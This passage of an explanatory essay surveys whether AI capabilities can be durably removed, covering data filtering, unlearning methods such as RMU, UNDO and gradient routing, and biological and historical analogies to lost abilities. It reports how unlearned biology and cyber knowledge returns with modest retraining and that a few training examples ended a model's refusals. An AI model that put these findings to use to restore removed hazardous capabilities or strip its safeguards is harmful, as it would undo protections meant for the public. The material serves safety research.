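The heaviest retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, about 0.06% of the amount of text in the original training. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or 34 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 chip-hours to train one of the models from scratch. The filtered models resisted this retraining, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that it is not a large amount in absolute terms and that anyone able to do it could continue for longer.

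They expect suitable data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions, which are fairly harmless by design, cost more than $200,000 to create. Collecting dangerous material of similar quality could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. If they are right, restricting access to the data would make filtering more durable. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to control certain data on infectious diseases the way hospitals control patient records. The plan could not control data already on the open web.

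Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of medical text it took for a model to catch up completely with its unfiltered twin. They compared filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning, a treatment meant to remove knowledge after training. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered models needed more text by these factors:

| Method | Text needed, relative to the unlearned model |
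|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 times |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 times |

The figure for document filtering is much lower than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The safeguards and tests were different, and the choice of threshold may also explain part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues accepted many false alarms to catch 98% of the unwanted documents, whereas Rathi and Radford balanced recall against precision. Medicine is also a far larger subject than biological threats, so more of it would have passed the filter in documents about other things.

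Larger filtered models needed less retraining to catch up, as a proportion of the computation originally used to train them. This proportion fell more steeply with size for the unlearned models. Filtering may therefore leave a bigger model with a larger gap in its knowledge, yet closing that gap may take proportionally less computation.

### Whether the capability was declined or lost

The filtered models discussed here do not refute the strict version of the ratchet, because a model that never learned something has not lost it. A filtered model usually comes from a new pre-training run, so it has no predecessor of the kind the strict version concerns. *Deep Ignorance* compares sister models, only one of which acquired the hazardous knowledge. OpenAI had used the same filters on GPT-4o, so gpt-oss may lack something that GPT-4o also lacked.

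These cases do count against the premise that nothing favours a less capable variant. The developers of Evo 2 extended their model from bacteria to nearly all of life, but deliberately left out one group of viruses. The result was still an improvement on the previous version, and they released it as one. Developers can evidently choose to omit a capability while improving the rest of the model, and in language models the filtering has taken less than 1% of the training budget.

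A model built from a filtered one should have the same gap unless somebody adds the relevant material. In *Deep Ignorance*, further training on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge. Developers can also reuse the filter, as OpenAI did. But they must choose to filter again for each new pre-training run, from the start of training, perhaps while competitors sell models without such gaps.

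The choice to leave material out is easiest when the capability depends on rare, specific facts that few customers need. Knowledge of dangerous pathogens comes close to this, although it has legitimate uses in medicine. Breaking into computer systems is a much harder case because it draws on the same programming skill that developers are trying to sell.

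## Removing a capability from a trained model

A developer has to filter data before pre-training begins. If the finished model contains unwanted knowledge, training a replacement on cleaner data costs about as much as training the original. A cheaper option is unlearning, which changes the trained model to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest.

Unlearning usually starts with a forget set of examples showing what the model should lose and a retain set showing what it should keep. By a common standard, used in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearning succeeds if the model then behaves much like one retrained from scratch without the forget set. This standard suits privacy cases, where someone wants a company to delete their records. For dangerous capabilities, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They train the model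 on the forget set again and measure how quickly the capability returns. Claiming that a capability is gone requires this stricter test, because the capability may only be latent.

### Scrambling the model's internal representations

The best-known method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with the WMDP questions. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text, so that the later layers receive little usable information.

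The engineer chooses a layer, picks a random direction $u$, and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Training then reduces a loss with two parts, averaged over many examples:

$$L(\theta) = \big\lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big\lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta_0}(x_r) \big\rVert^2.$$

$h_\theta(x)$ is the chosen layer's activations on a text $x$, and $\theta_0$ is the original weights. The first part is small when a text $x_f$ from the forget set produces activations close to the random target $c\,u$, where $c$ sets how far away the target is. The second part is small when a text $x_r$ from the retain set produces the same activations as it did with the original weights. $\lambda$ sets how much the second part counts.

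A small example shows why the choice of retain set matters. Suppose a layer computes a single number, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and that hazardous text has the inputs (1, 0) while ordinary biology has (0.6, 0.8). To move the number for hazardous text from 1 to 5, training can raise $w_1$ by 4, but this also raises the number for ordinary biology by 2.4. If the retain set includes ordinary biology, training can also lower $w_2$ by 3, which cancels that shift. If it doesn't, the model gets worse at ordinary biology and the loss doesn't measure the damage.

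Lee and colleagues compared RMU with MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens when it reads text from the forget set. They taught small models arithmetic and then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. After RMU, a model scored 6.8% on the unwanted operations and 62% on the wanted ones. After MaxEnt, the scores were 1.3% and 80%. In ordinary use, both methods remove nearly all of the unwanted skill, but the harm to neighbouring skills depends a good deal on the method.

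### Erased or hidden?

Unlearning looks much less effective once somebody trains the models further. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several unlearning methods using the same logic as Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people. After unlearning, they retrained the models on some of the facts it was meant to remove, then asked about others that the models couldn't have guessed from the first group. For facts learned in pre-training, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the information had evidently stayed in the weights.

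Deeb and Roger also found that the choice of facts affects the result. Many researchers test unlearning on new facts they have taught the model in a short extra round of training. Such tests may overstate how robust unlearning is for knowledge from pre-training, which is the kind that matters for dangerous capabilities.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) similarly concluded, using three popular sets of unlearning tests, that current methods suppress a model's outputs but don't make it forget robustly.

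Later work mostly agrees, but it also shows that robustness tests can easily mislead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) examined versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning on WMDP material. After a modest amount of further training, the RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on biology and computer security, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained very little because their general abilities had collapsed and they could no longer relearn much of anything. Versions that unlearning had barely changed regained nothing because they had nothing to regain. Low recovery therefore indicates resistance to relearning only if the model first lost the knowledge and still works otherwise.

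The loss is sometimes permanent, often because unlearning has damaged the model's internal representations. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) distinguishes this irreversible forgetting from reversible forgetting, where the model's outputs collapse but its internal features survive. Which of the two occurs depends on the task and the training settings.

One explanation for the quick recoveries is that unlearning often changes the weights very little. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied this in small networks that learn to recognise logical clauses and are simple enough that researchers could locate each clause in the weights. After they erased one clause and trained the network on unrelated ones, the erased clause could re-emerge. The weights consistently moved back along the line the erasure had taken, perhaps because the erased clause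 shared features with the others and training on the others rebuilt them. In the RMU example, the whole change was +4 in one weight and −3 in the other, so undoing it would take no new knowledge of the hazardous text.

Lee and colleagues showed that a model can match the outputs of one that never had a capability without having fully lost that capability itself. They trained one model on English and Korean text, and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until almost no difference remained. By the privacy standard, this is about as good as unlearning can get. Yet when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the oracle in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

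The first and third models had the same teacher and gave nearly the same outputs, but only one of them had ever encoded any Korean in its weights. A developer who tests only a model's outputs cannot detect that difference.

### Ordinary training that brings knowledge back

Deliberate restoration of a capability is a concern when someone has stolen or downloaded the weights. A developer may also restore a capability unintentionally, and this finding matters more for the ratchet.

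*From Dormant to Deleted* gives unusually clean evidence that image classifiers can recover a deleted capability without seeing the deleted data again. After unlearning, the classifiers labelled about 50% of the deleted images correctly. Further training on only the retained images raised this to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never seen the deleted images stayed at 50% after the same training, so general improvement can't explain the recovery. The effect appeared with a wide variety of unlearning methods. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that language models can also recover forgotten content during training on harmless data. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues found that training on encyclopaedia text undid circuit breaking.

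Part of the problem may be that leaving out some training material can change how a model handles the rest. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) analyses a simple network and a dataset in which a certain combination of inputs predicts the right answer on all the retained examples and the wrong one on the deleted examples. Removing even a tiny group of examples can change which pattern training favours, so a network retrained from scratch would rely on a different pattern from the original. The paper proves that some common unlearning methods don't reach that solution. They leave a network that still relies on the old pattern, which may only become apparent when somebody trains it further.

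Deletions can also interfere with each other. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes erasing a fact about the Eiffel Tower from three small language models and then erasing two unrelated facts. One model, Qwen2-0.5B, originally gave the right answer a probability of about 95%. The first erasure cut this to roughly 1 in 7,400, and the later ones raised it to about 1 in 130 (probabilities converted from the paper's logarithmic losses). The model would still almost never give the answer unprompted, but the probability had risen more than fiftyfold without anyone trying to bring the fact back. A second model also regained part of the fact, while the third had hardly known it to begin with. In experiments with image models, *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that later deletions often worked less well than earlier ones, and that deleted items could become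 recognisable again.

There is some evidence that deletions can last. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) introduces a method called JensUn++ and reports that its deletions survived further training on harmless data and held up when the researchers removed four topics one after another. The tests used three language models with up to nine billion weights. This is encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own method, and surviving harmless training is easier than surviving an attempt to restore the knowledge.

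Developers put a commercial model through many rounds of post-training, and often build its successor from it. If a capability was removed from Version 5 by shallow unlearning, ordinary work on Version 6 may bring it back, even though no test rewarded it and nobody wanted it. A capability could persist in a lineage this way without any selection in its favour, a possibility that Lin and colleagues' argument leaves out. A developer therefore has to repeat the test for the removed capability after every later round of training.

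### Distilling the model into fresh weights

The third model in the Korean experiment suggests that if traces of a capability remain in the old weights, the developer can discard those weights and train a new model. Lee and colleagues first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then use distillation to train a student with random starting weights to imitate the unlearned model. The unlearned model no longer shows the unwanted capability, and the student has no old traces of it to recover.

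The students were much more resistant to relearning than their teachers, both for Korean and for multiplication and division. Some relearned almost as slowly as a model that had never trained on the unwanted material, so by that standard these losses are close to real. The result was weakest for RMU in the arithmetic test, where the unlearned teacher had kept more of the unwanted skill and lost more of the rest. Incomplete unlearning in the teacher limits the method, because a student can pick up a surprising amount from a teacher's outputs, as Hinton and colleagues found with their handwritten threes.

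Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. They damage the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to give up, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With both at 1, nothing of the old model remains. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the values in their main comparison, a weight of 2 and a noise value of 0.5 give $0.8 + 0.03 = 0.83$, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. They then repair the model by distilling the undamaged version into it, and stop once it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skills, or after one pass through the pre-training data. The repair restores what the teacher's outputs exercise,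 while the hidden remains of the unwanted skill stay damaged.

More damage makes the removal more durable, but repairing the model then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It still used 60–80% as much computation as retraining, but it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

The results on a real pre-trained model were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied a mild form of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, to remove WMDP knowledge. Relearning became slower for both biology and computer security, but the general-knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between slower relearning and lost general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on only 0.015%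 as much text as its original training used. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a longer repair with more computing power.

Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, so unlearning before distillation would add little cost. The removal would be fairly durable in the small model, but the large model would keep the capability unless the developer released only its unlearned version and deleted the original.

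### Confining a subject to one part of the network

The difficulty with all these methods is that knowledge of a subject spreads through weights that also serve other purposes. Researchers can instead train the model so that this knowledge collects in one part of the model. Alex Cloud and others proposed this approach, called gradient routing, in 2024. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025).

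Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In the larger of the two experiments, this was one of the 32 attention heads in each block of layers (the components that gather information from earlier in the text) and 64 of its 4,096 neurons. The developer also labels some of the text. Training then treats a passage according to its label:

| Text | Reserved part while the model predicts | Weights that training changes |
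|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | switched on | only the reserved part |
| Labelled as something else | switched off | only the rest of the network |
| Unlabelled | switched on | all of them |

For a passage on the unwanted subject, the program computes the gradient for the whole network but sets it to zero outside the reserved part:

$$\nabla_\theta L \;\rightarrow\; \big(\nabla_{\theta_{\text{reserved}}} L,\; 0\big).$$

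The training described in the second row of the table teaches the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. When training ends, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero, which removes much of the unwanted knowledge.

SGTM does better than data filtering when labels are missing. An overlooked document on the unwanted subject tends to change the reserved part of the model, because that part is already involved in predicting such text. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. This leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only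 64 million weights.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then retrained it on biology until it predicted biological text as well as an ordinary model, and did the same with models that had been trained on filtered data or treated with RMU. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

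| Method | Training steps until biology returned | Biology text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the original training data, or about 137 million tokens. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology after SGTM took about two thirds as much biological text, which is close to learning the subject again from the beginning. After RMU, it took about a tenth as much.

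The method slows the learning of everything else, and Shilov and colleagues estimate that reaching the same general knowledge takes 5% or 6% more computation. Some of the apparent robustness may come from the model being slightly worse overall. When they compared it with a weakly filtered model, whose training they had stopped early to match the two in general knowledge, the difference in relearning disappeared in the later stages.

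The models were also too small to give useful results on WMDP questions, so the researchers measured how well the models predicted text instead of testing a dangerous skill. The Spanish and the biology each made up a larger share of the training data than weapons knowledge would. As with filtering, the developer has to choose the subject before pre-training starts, so this method can't help with an existing model.

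Shilov and colleagues present getting two models from a single training run as an advantage. The developer could give the complete model to trusted users, such as researchers working on defences against disease, and release the other to everyone else. The released model would lack the capability, but the developer would still have it, and serving the trusted users would be a reason to keep it.

### Claude Opus 4.7

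These experiments used small or openly available models, but at least one leading company has tried to weaken a chosen capability in a commercial model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities (its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software). A week earlier, the company had announced that it would limit the release of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the risks such capabilities pose, and would test new safeguards on less capable models first.

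ITPro, a trade publication, took the statement to mean that Anthropic had actively toned the model down. The word "experimented" supports only a weaker claim, because an experiment can fail. The statement also leaves open what method the company used, and whether it tried to remove knowledge already in the weights or to prevent the model from learning it.

The public figures don't isolate the effect of the reduction. The security blogger jcmunera gives scores of 73.1% for Opus 4.7 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in real software, and treats the gap as intentional. But Mythos Preview was the stronger model overall, so it would probably have scored higher anyway. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 is more informative. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's safety report, the two had similar cyber abilities, although Opus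 4.7 was more capable overall. This could be because the reduction held back cyber skills while others improved, or because that round of training happened to do little for cyber skills. Only a sister model, trained in the same way but without the reduction, could distinguish these explanations, much as *Deep Ignorance* compared filtered and unfiltered models.

Even on the favourable reading, Opus 4.7 could do roughly what Opus 4.6 could. Anthropic would have prevented a gain without causing a loss, so the case doesn't refute the strict version of the ratchet. But like data filtering, it counts against the premise that nothing favours a less capable variant.

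It is unclear whether later models kept the reduction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 appeared in May, about six weeks after the release of Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes an upgrade to Opus 4.8 with gains in computer use, long tasks and several kinds of coding. Breaking into a system draws on the same skills, so I expect general improvements like these to erode a reduction unless the company renews it for each model. A higher score in a later model wouldn't settle whether the reduction had been lost, because the score might have risen further without it.

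### Why restricted access is different

Opus 4.7 also came with automatic safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests, and security professionals could apply to a verification programme to do legitimate work. Such safeguards control who can use a capability without removing it from the model.

Two later releases show more clearly the difference between removing a capability and restricting access to it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI gives a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities. Someone who compared only the public versions with the less restricted ones might mistakenly conclude that the companies had removed capabilities from the models.

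Neither is a counterexample to the ratchet, because preventing a model from using a capability doesn't remove it. Fable 5.1 has every capability that Mythos 5.1 has, since the underlying model is the same. If the safeguard is separate software, the company can restore the missing behaviour by switching off the safeguard, without any data or retraining. If the model itself was trained to refuse, restoring the behaviour takes a little more, but Zheng and colleagues found that ten training examples were enough to end a Llama model's refusals.

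A customer may see no difference between a restricted model and one that has lost the capability. But a thief who copied the restricted model's weights would have the whole capability, while one who copied a model after SGTM or thorough distillation would have to teach it the missing subject almost from the beginning.

Restricting access to a capability has a commercial advantage over removing it. The company can sell the capability to hospitals, banks or security firms with a good use for it, and can change who gets it without further training. A company that truly removed the capability would need a second model to serve those customers. Most developers will probably prefer to keep the capability and guard it, particularly for cyber skills, which the same customers want for defence.

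## Lost abilities in biology and technology

Developers have to make a deliberate effort to remove a capability from a model, and they often have commercial reasons not to. The ratchet argument also depends on a false premise about biology, borrowed by Lin and colleagues, that evolution never favours the loss of an ability. Animals and microbes often lose abilities that served their ancestors well, and people seem to have lost useful techniques too.

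### Why cavefish lost their eyes

*Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023) cites an estimate that evolution produces about ten losses for every advance. Cave animals are the most obvious examples. Hundreds and probably thousands of underground lineages, including flatworms, salamanders and fish, have partly or completely lost their eyes and colouring.

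Most of the experiments use the Mexican cavefish, *Astyanax mexicanus*, because a sighted form of the species still lives in nearby rivers and can breed with the blind cave form. Biologists disagree about why the cave form lost its sight.

One explanation is energy. Eyes and the parts of the brain that serve them are expensive to run, and food is hard to find in the dark. Researchers who measured the metabolic rate of this tissue directly concluded that a fish without eyes would save a substantial amount of energy. The saving probably comes from not maintaining eyes, since cavefish embryos still grow them and the eyes degenerate later. But it isn't certain that the fish were short of food. Charles Breder, who studied them in their caves, doubted it. (Cavefish save energy in other ways as well. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian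 Rhythm in Metabolism*, put the saving from having no daily metabolic rhythm at 27%, which is separate from the cost of eyes.)

Eye loss could also be a side effect of a useful change, because one gene can affect several traits. The gene *sonic hedgehog* is more active in cavefish embryos than in those of river fish. When researchers altered its activity, they changed the eyes, the number of taste buds and the size of the jaw. The same change may therefore have improved the fish's sense of taste and reduced their sight. It is still unclear whether the gene's natural activity is high enough to do this. Smaller eyes don't seem to help with feeding directly. Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, crossed the two forms and found that young hybrids with reduced eyes were no better at catching prey in the dark.

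The third explanation needs no benefit at all. In a dark cave, a mutation that damages the eyes does no harm, so selection doesn't remove it. Suppose such mutations arise in a gene at a rate $u$ per generation, in a population of effective size $N$. The probability that a damaged version has completely replaced the working one after $t$ generations is about

$$P(t) = 1 - (4Nu + 1)\,e^{-ut}.$$

With $u$ at 1 in 100,000 and $N$ at 200, this gives 63% after 100,000 generations. Culver and colleagues report the same percentage for 50,000 years at five years per generation, but that is only 10,000 generations, which gives about 9%. But laboratory fish reproduce after about six months, and the most thorough study estimates that the two forms separated 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago. That gives a probability of 80% to 85%, so a gene has probably had enough time to decay without any selection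 against it.

River fish that stray into the caves complicate this because they bring back working genes. In one model that Culver and colleagues review, decay without selection can be the main cause of blindness only if immigration is rarer than mutation. For selection to be the main cause, the advantage of blindness must be more than 48 times the immigration rate.

Culver and colleagues conclude that eye loss probably resulted from both selection and decay unaided by selection. The relative importance of the two may differ between species. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes blind cave fish that still generate electric fields, which can use up to a quarter of a fish's energy. These fish evidently have enough food, so saving energy is a poor explanation for the loss of their eyes.

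The cavefish count against the ratchet's premise whether selection favoured losing the eyes, favoured something else that damaged them, or stopped protecting them. If "more capable" only means "more successful at reproducing", the premise is true by definition and no longer implies that any particular ability will survive. This is the problem with replying that a blind fish isn't "less capable" because it is better suited to a cave.

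### Microbes that leave work to their neighbours

Experiments on bacteria can show more directly that losing a gene is an advantage. *Copy-number changes in evolution* describes experiments in which a surprisingly high proportion of deletions made *Salmonella* grow faster. Many of the genes were apparently a burden in the laboratory, where conditions were constant. In similar experiments on *Methylobacterium*, the benefit did not come simply from having less DNA to copy. Disuse also has a large effect in nature. The bacterium that causes leprosy now lives inside its host's cells, and according to *Interactions in the microbiome* it carries more than 1,000 broken genes, many left over from abilities it no longer needs.

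A microbe can also lose a function it still needs if its neighbours provide it. Jeffrey Morris and colleagues proposed this in 2012 as the Black Queen hypothesis. Their original example was *Prochlorococcus*, a very common photosynthetic ocean microbe that has lost catalase, an enzyme that breaks down harmful hydrogen peroxide. Other microbes remove peroxide from the surrounding water, which protects *Prochlorococcus* without it spending resources on making the enzyme. Morris and colleagues attributed this protection to bacteria that feed on organic matter. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* suggests that competing photosynthetic microbes also helped.

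The community as a whole keeps the function because the advantage of losing it shrinks as producers become scarce. Suppose, for example, that making a protective substance reduces a cell's growth by 0.3 units. If a share $p$ of the cells make it, each producer gains $1-p$ units from its own supply compared with a cell that relies on the others. When 90% are producers, a producer gains 0.1 units but loses 0.3, so non-producers spread until producers fall to 70%, where the gain equals the loss.

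A microbe also needs a reliable supply of a substance to gain from losing the ability to make it. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* describes an experiment with *E. coli* mutants that could not make certain amino acids. Normal cells nearby leaked very little of these amino acids, and clusters of mutants used it up. The mutants grew faster than normal cells only when the researchers added amino acids or when leakage passed a threshold.

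### The general condition

A function disappears if it costs more than it is worth, or if selection is too weak to repair the damage it suffers. A simple model covers both cases. Let $s$ be the advantage of having the function after subtracting its cost, and let $u$ be the chance per generation that a mutation breaks it. In a large population that reproduces by copying itself, and in which broken versions never recover, the share that keeps the function settles at

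$$1 - \frac{u}{s} \quad \text{if } s > u, \qquad \text{and at } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If mutations break the function at a rate $u$ of 1 in 100,000 per generation and the function gives a net advantage $s$ of 1%, then 99.9% of the population keeps it. If the advantage is only 1 in 200,000, the function eventually disappears even though it is slightly useful, because mutations break it faster than selection removes the broken versions. If the function does more harm than good, $s$ is negative and selection speeds up the loss.

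Lin and colleagues' premise concerns only whether a function's advantage, $s$, is ever negative. Even if $s$ were never negative, a lineage could still lose every function for which $s$ was smaller than the function's rate of damage.

### Skill loss in Tasmania

People can lose a technique while trying to preserve it. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more.

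The archaeological evidence is best for bone tools. At one site, Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Some of them were probably used for making warm clothing, which the Tasmanians also seem to have lost. The evidence on fishing is weaker. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich accepts this doubt and says his argument doesn't depend on fishing.

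In his model, everyone in a pool of $N$ learners tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount $\alpha$, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. Copies also vary, by an amount $\beta$, so a few learners may surpass their teacher through luck or experiment. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

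A larger pool is more likely to contain a learner who does better than the teacher, and the next generation copies that person. If the pool is too small, even the best copy tends to fall short and the skill declines. The skill improves only if

$$N > e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}.$$

Henrich puts the pool for a typical Tasmanian skill at about 800 people, after leaving out children, older people and those of the other sex. Suppose it had been 4,000 before the island was cut off. For two skills that differ only in difficulty, the model gives the following changes per generation, in units of $\beta$:

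| Skill | 4,000 learners | 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Easier ($\alpha/\beta = 7$) | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| Harder ($\alpha/\beta = 8$) | +0.87 | −0.74 |

The easier skill keeps improving, though more slowly, while the harder one starts to decay. This fits the Tasmanian record, in which stone tools became somewhat finer as bone tools disappeared.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the model. They object mainly that its result depends on people copying the best performer, whereas studies of small societies suggest that children mostly learn from their parents. In simulations where people copied only their parents, or copied whatever was most common, population size had no effect on skill. Henrich had already shown that adding some learning from parents slows the change without moving the threshold, but this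 holds only if people copy the best performer at least some of the time. The two results are therefore compatible, and the question is how people in Tasmania learned.

Vaesen and colleagues also point out that a shrinking population has other options, such as practising more, trading, or continuing to use nets that catch 90 fish instead of 100. Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up some techniques because they no longer needed them, for example because grease protected the skin better than clothing. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, where the climate was at least as harsh, used bows, nets, bone tools and sewn clothing. The comparison makes climate unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it doesn't confirm Henrich's own explanation, because the two peoples differed in more than population size and contact with outsiders.

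The decline of bone tools is better established than its cause. If Henrich is right about the cause, the case is especially strong evidence against the ratchet argument, because the skill decayed even though everyone was selecting the best available version.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Written records may not be enough to preserve a skill, even in a modern industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on knowledge held by people. They argue that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and later builders would have to reinvent them.

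The argument rests on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes from the two sociologists. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge passes mainly from person to person, because nobody has put it into words or symbols and perhaps nobody can.

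MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints the article with its three bodies of evidence. The first is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The basic physics was largely settled when the laboratory opened, and its founders at first planned for only a few dozen scientists and assistants. Within three years it had about 3,000 technical staff, because building a working device was far harder than the founders had expected.

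MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that interpreting computer models took experienced judgement, and that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to put what designers know into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. In the late 1980s the United States had perhaps 50 to 70 experienced designers, depending on whom they asked.

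Finally, the Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to reproduce an American design, yet much of their work resembled inventing it again.

The interviews are the weakest part of this evidence, because some of the people interviewed were campaigning against a ban on nuclear testing and had an interest in presenting their judgement as irreplaceable. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this. The history of the early programmes is less open to that objection, but it shows that the knowledge was hard to acquire, which is only indirect evidence that a country could lose it.

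Rebuilding would also be easier than the first invention. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that later designers would know the task was possible and roughly how hard it was, that they could draw on related skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work, and that there might be simpler ways to make a crude weapon. They therefore expect deliberate uninvention to require more than stopping design work. Ritchie (2023) similarly argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that lasting disarmament means dismantling a whole system of materials, institutions and skills, with the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of it.

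### Where the comparison with AI holds

To save money, a buyer who needs one job done has reason to prefer a small model without unnecessary abilities, just as a fish that is short of food in a dark cave may do better without eyes.

Disuse also has a similar effect in models, because training that never exercises an old skill doesn't correct damage to it. A model can lose a skill much faster than a gene decays, but fresh pre-training data can restore the skill, similar to how river fish bring working genes into a cave population.

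An acceptance test that doesn't measure a skill gives it no advantage, so in the general condition the skill's $s$ is zero or, if the skill takes up space, negative. The comparison with biology is looser here, because training doesn't change weights at random. An untested skill may survive because it shares much of its machinery with a tested one. Shared genes presumably protect some unused traits in the same way, although in the cavefish they may have contributed to the loss of one.

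The Black Queen hypothesis also has a partial counterpart in agents. The skill-library system described earlier retires a written skill once the underlying model can do the task unaided, so one part of the agent drops what another part supplies. Similarly, a model that always has a search engine could probably manage with fewer facts in its weights. If someone then removed the search engine, the agent would lose the ability to supply the missing facts.

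### Where exact copying breaks the comparison

The comparison fails for stored AI models, because anyone with access to the weights can copy them without error and check that the copy is identical. In Henrich's model, perfect copying means that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, so average skill stays the same regardless of population size. One person with a good copy can therefore preserve an AI model as well as a large community could.

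Many of a model's skills are also tacit in one respect, since nobody can write them out as instructions. Tacit skills are hard to store or transfer in people, but a model's are saved in a computer file, which a developer can pass on without understanding it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore gives little reason to expect a saved model to lose its abilities when its makers retire.

Storing an unused model also costs little. A fish needs energy to maintain its eyes whether or not it uses them, and a craft survives only if somebody practises it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The disk can fail and a developer can delete the file, but a few spare copies make accidental loss unlikely. Running the model again also requires suitable chips and software, which somebody may have to maintain or rebuild.

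Exact copying preserves only the saved version of a model, so a successor can still lose skills through further training or distillation. The skill of making models is easier to lose than the models themselves because it depends partly on the experience of engineers, who may leave or forget what they did. If a company lost both its engineers and its saved weights, it would be closer to the position MacKenzie and Spinardi describe.

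## Whether a loss in one model lasts among developers and in the world

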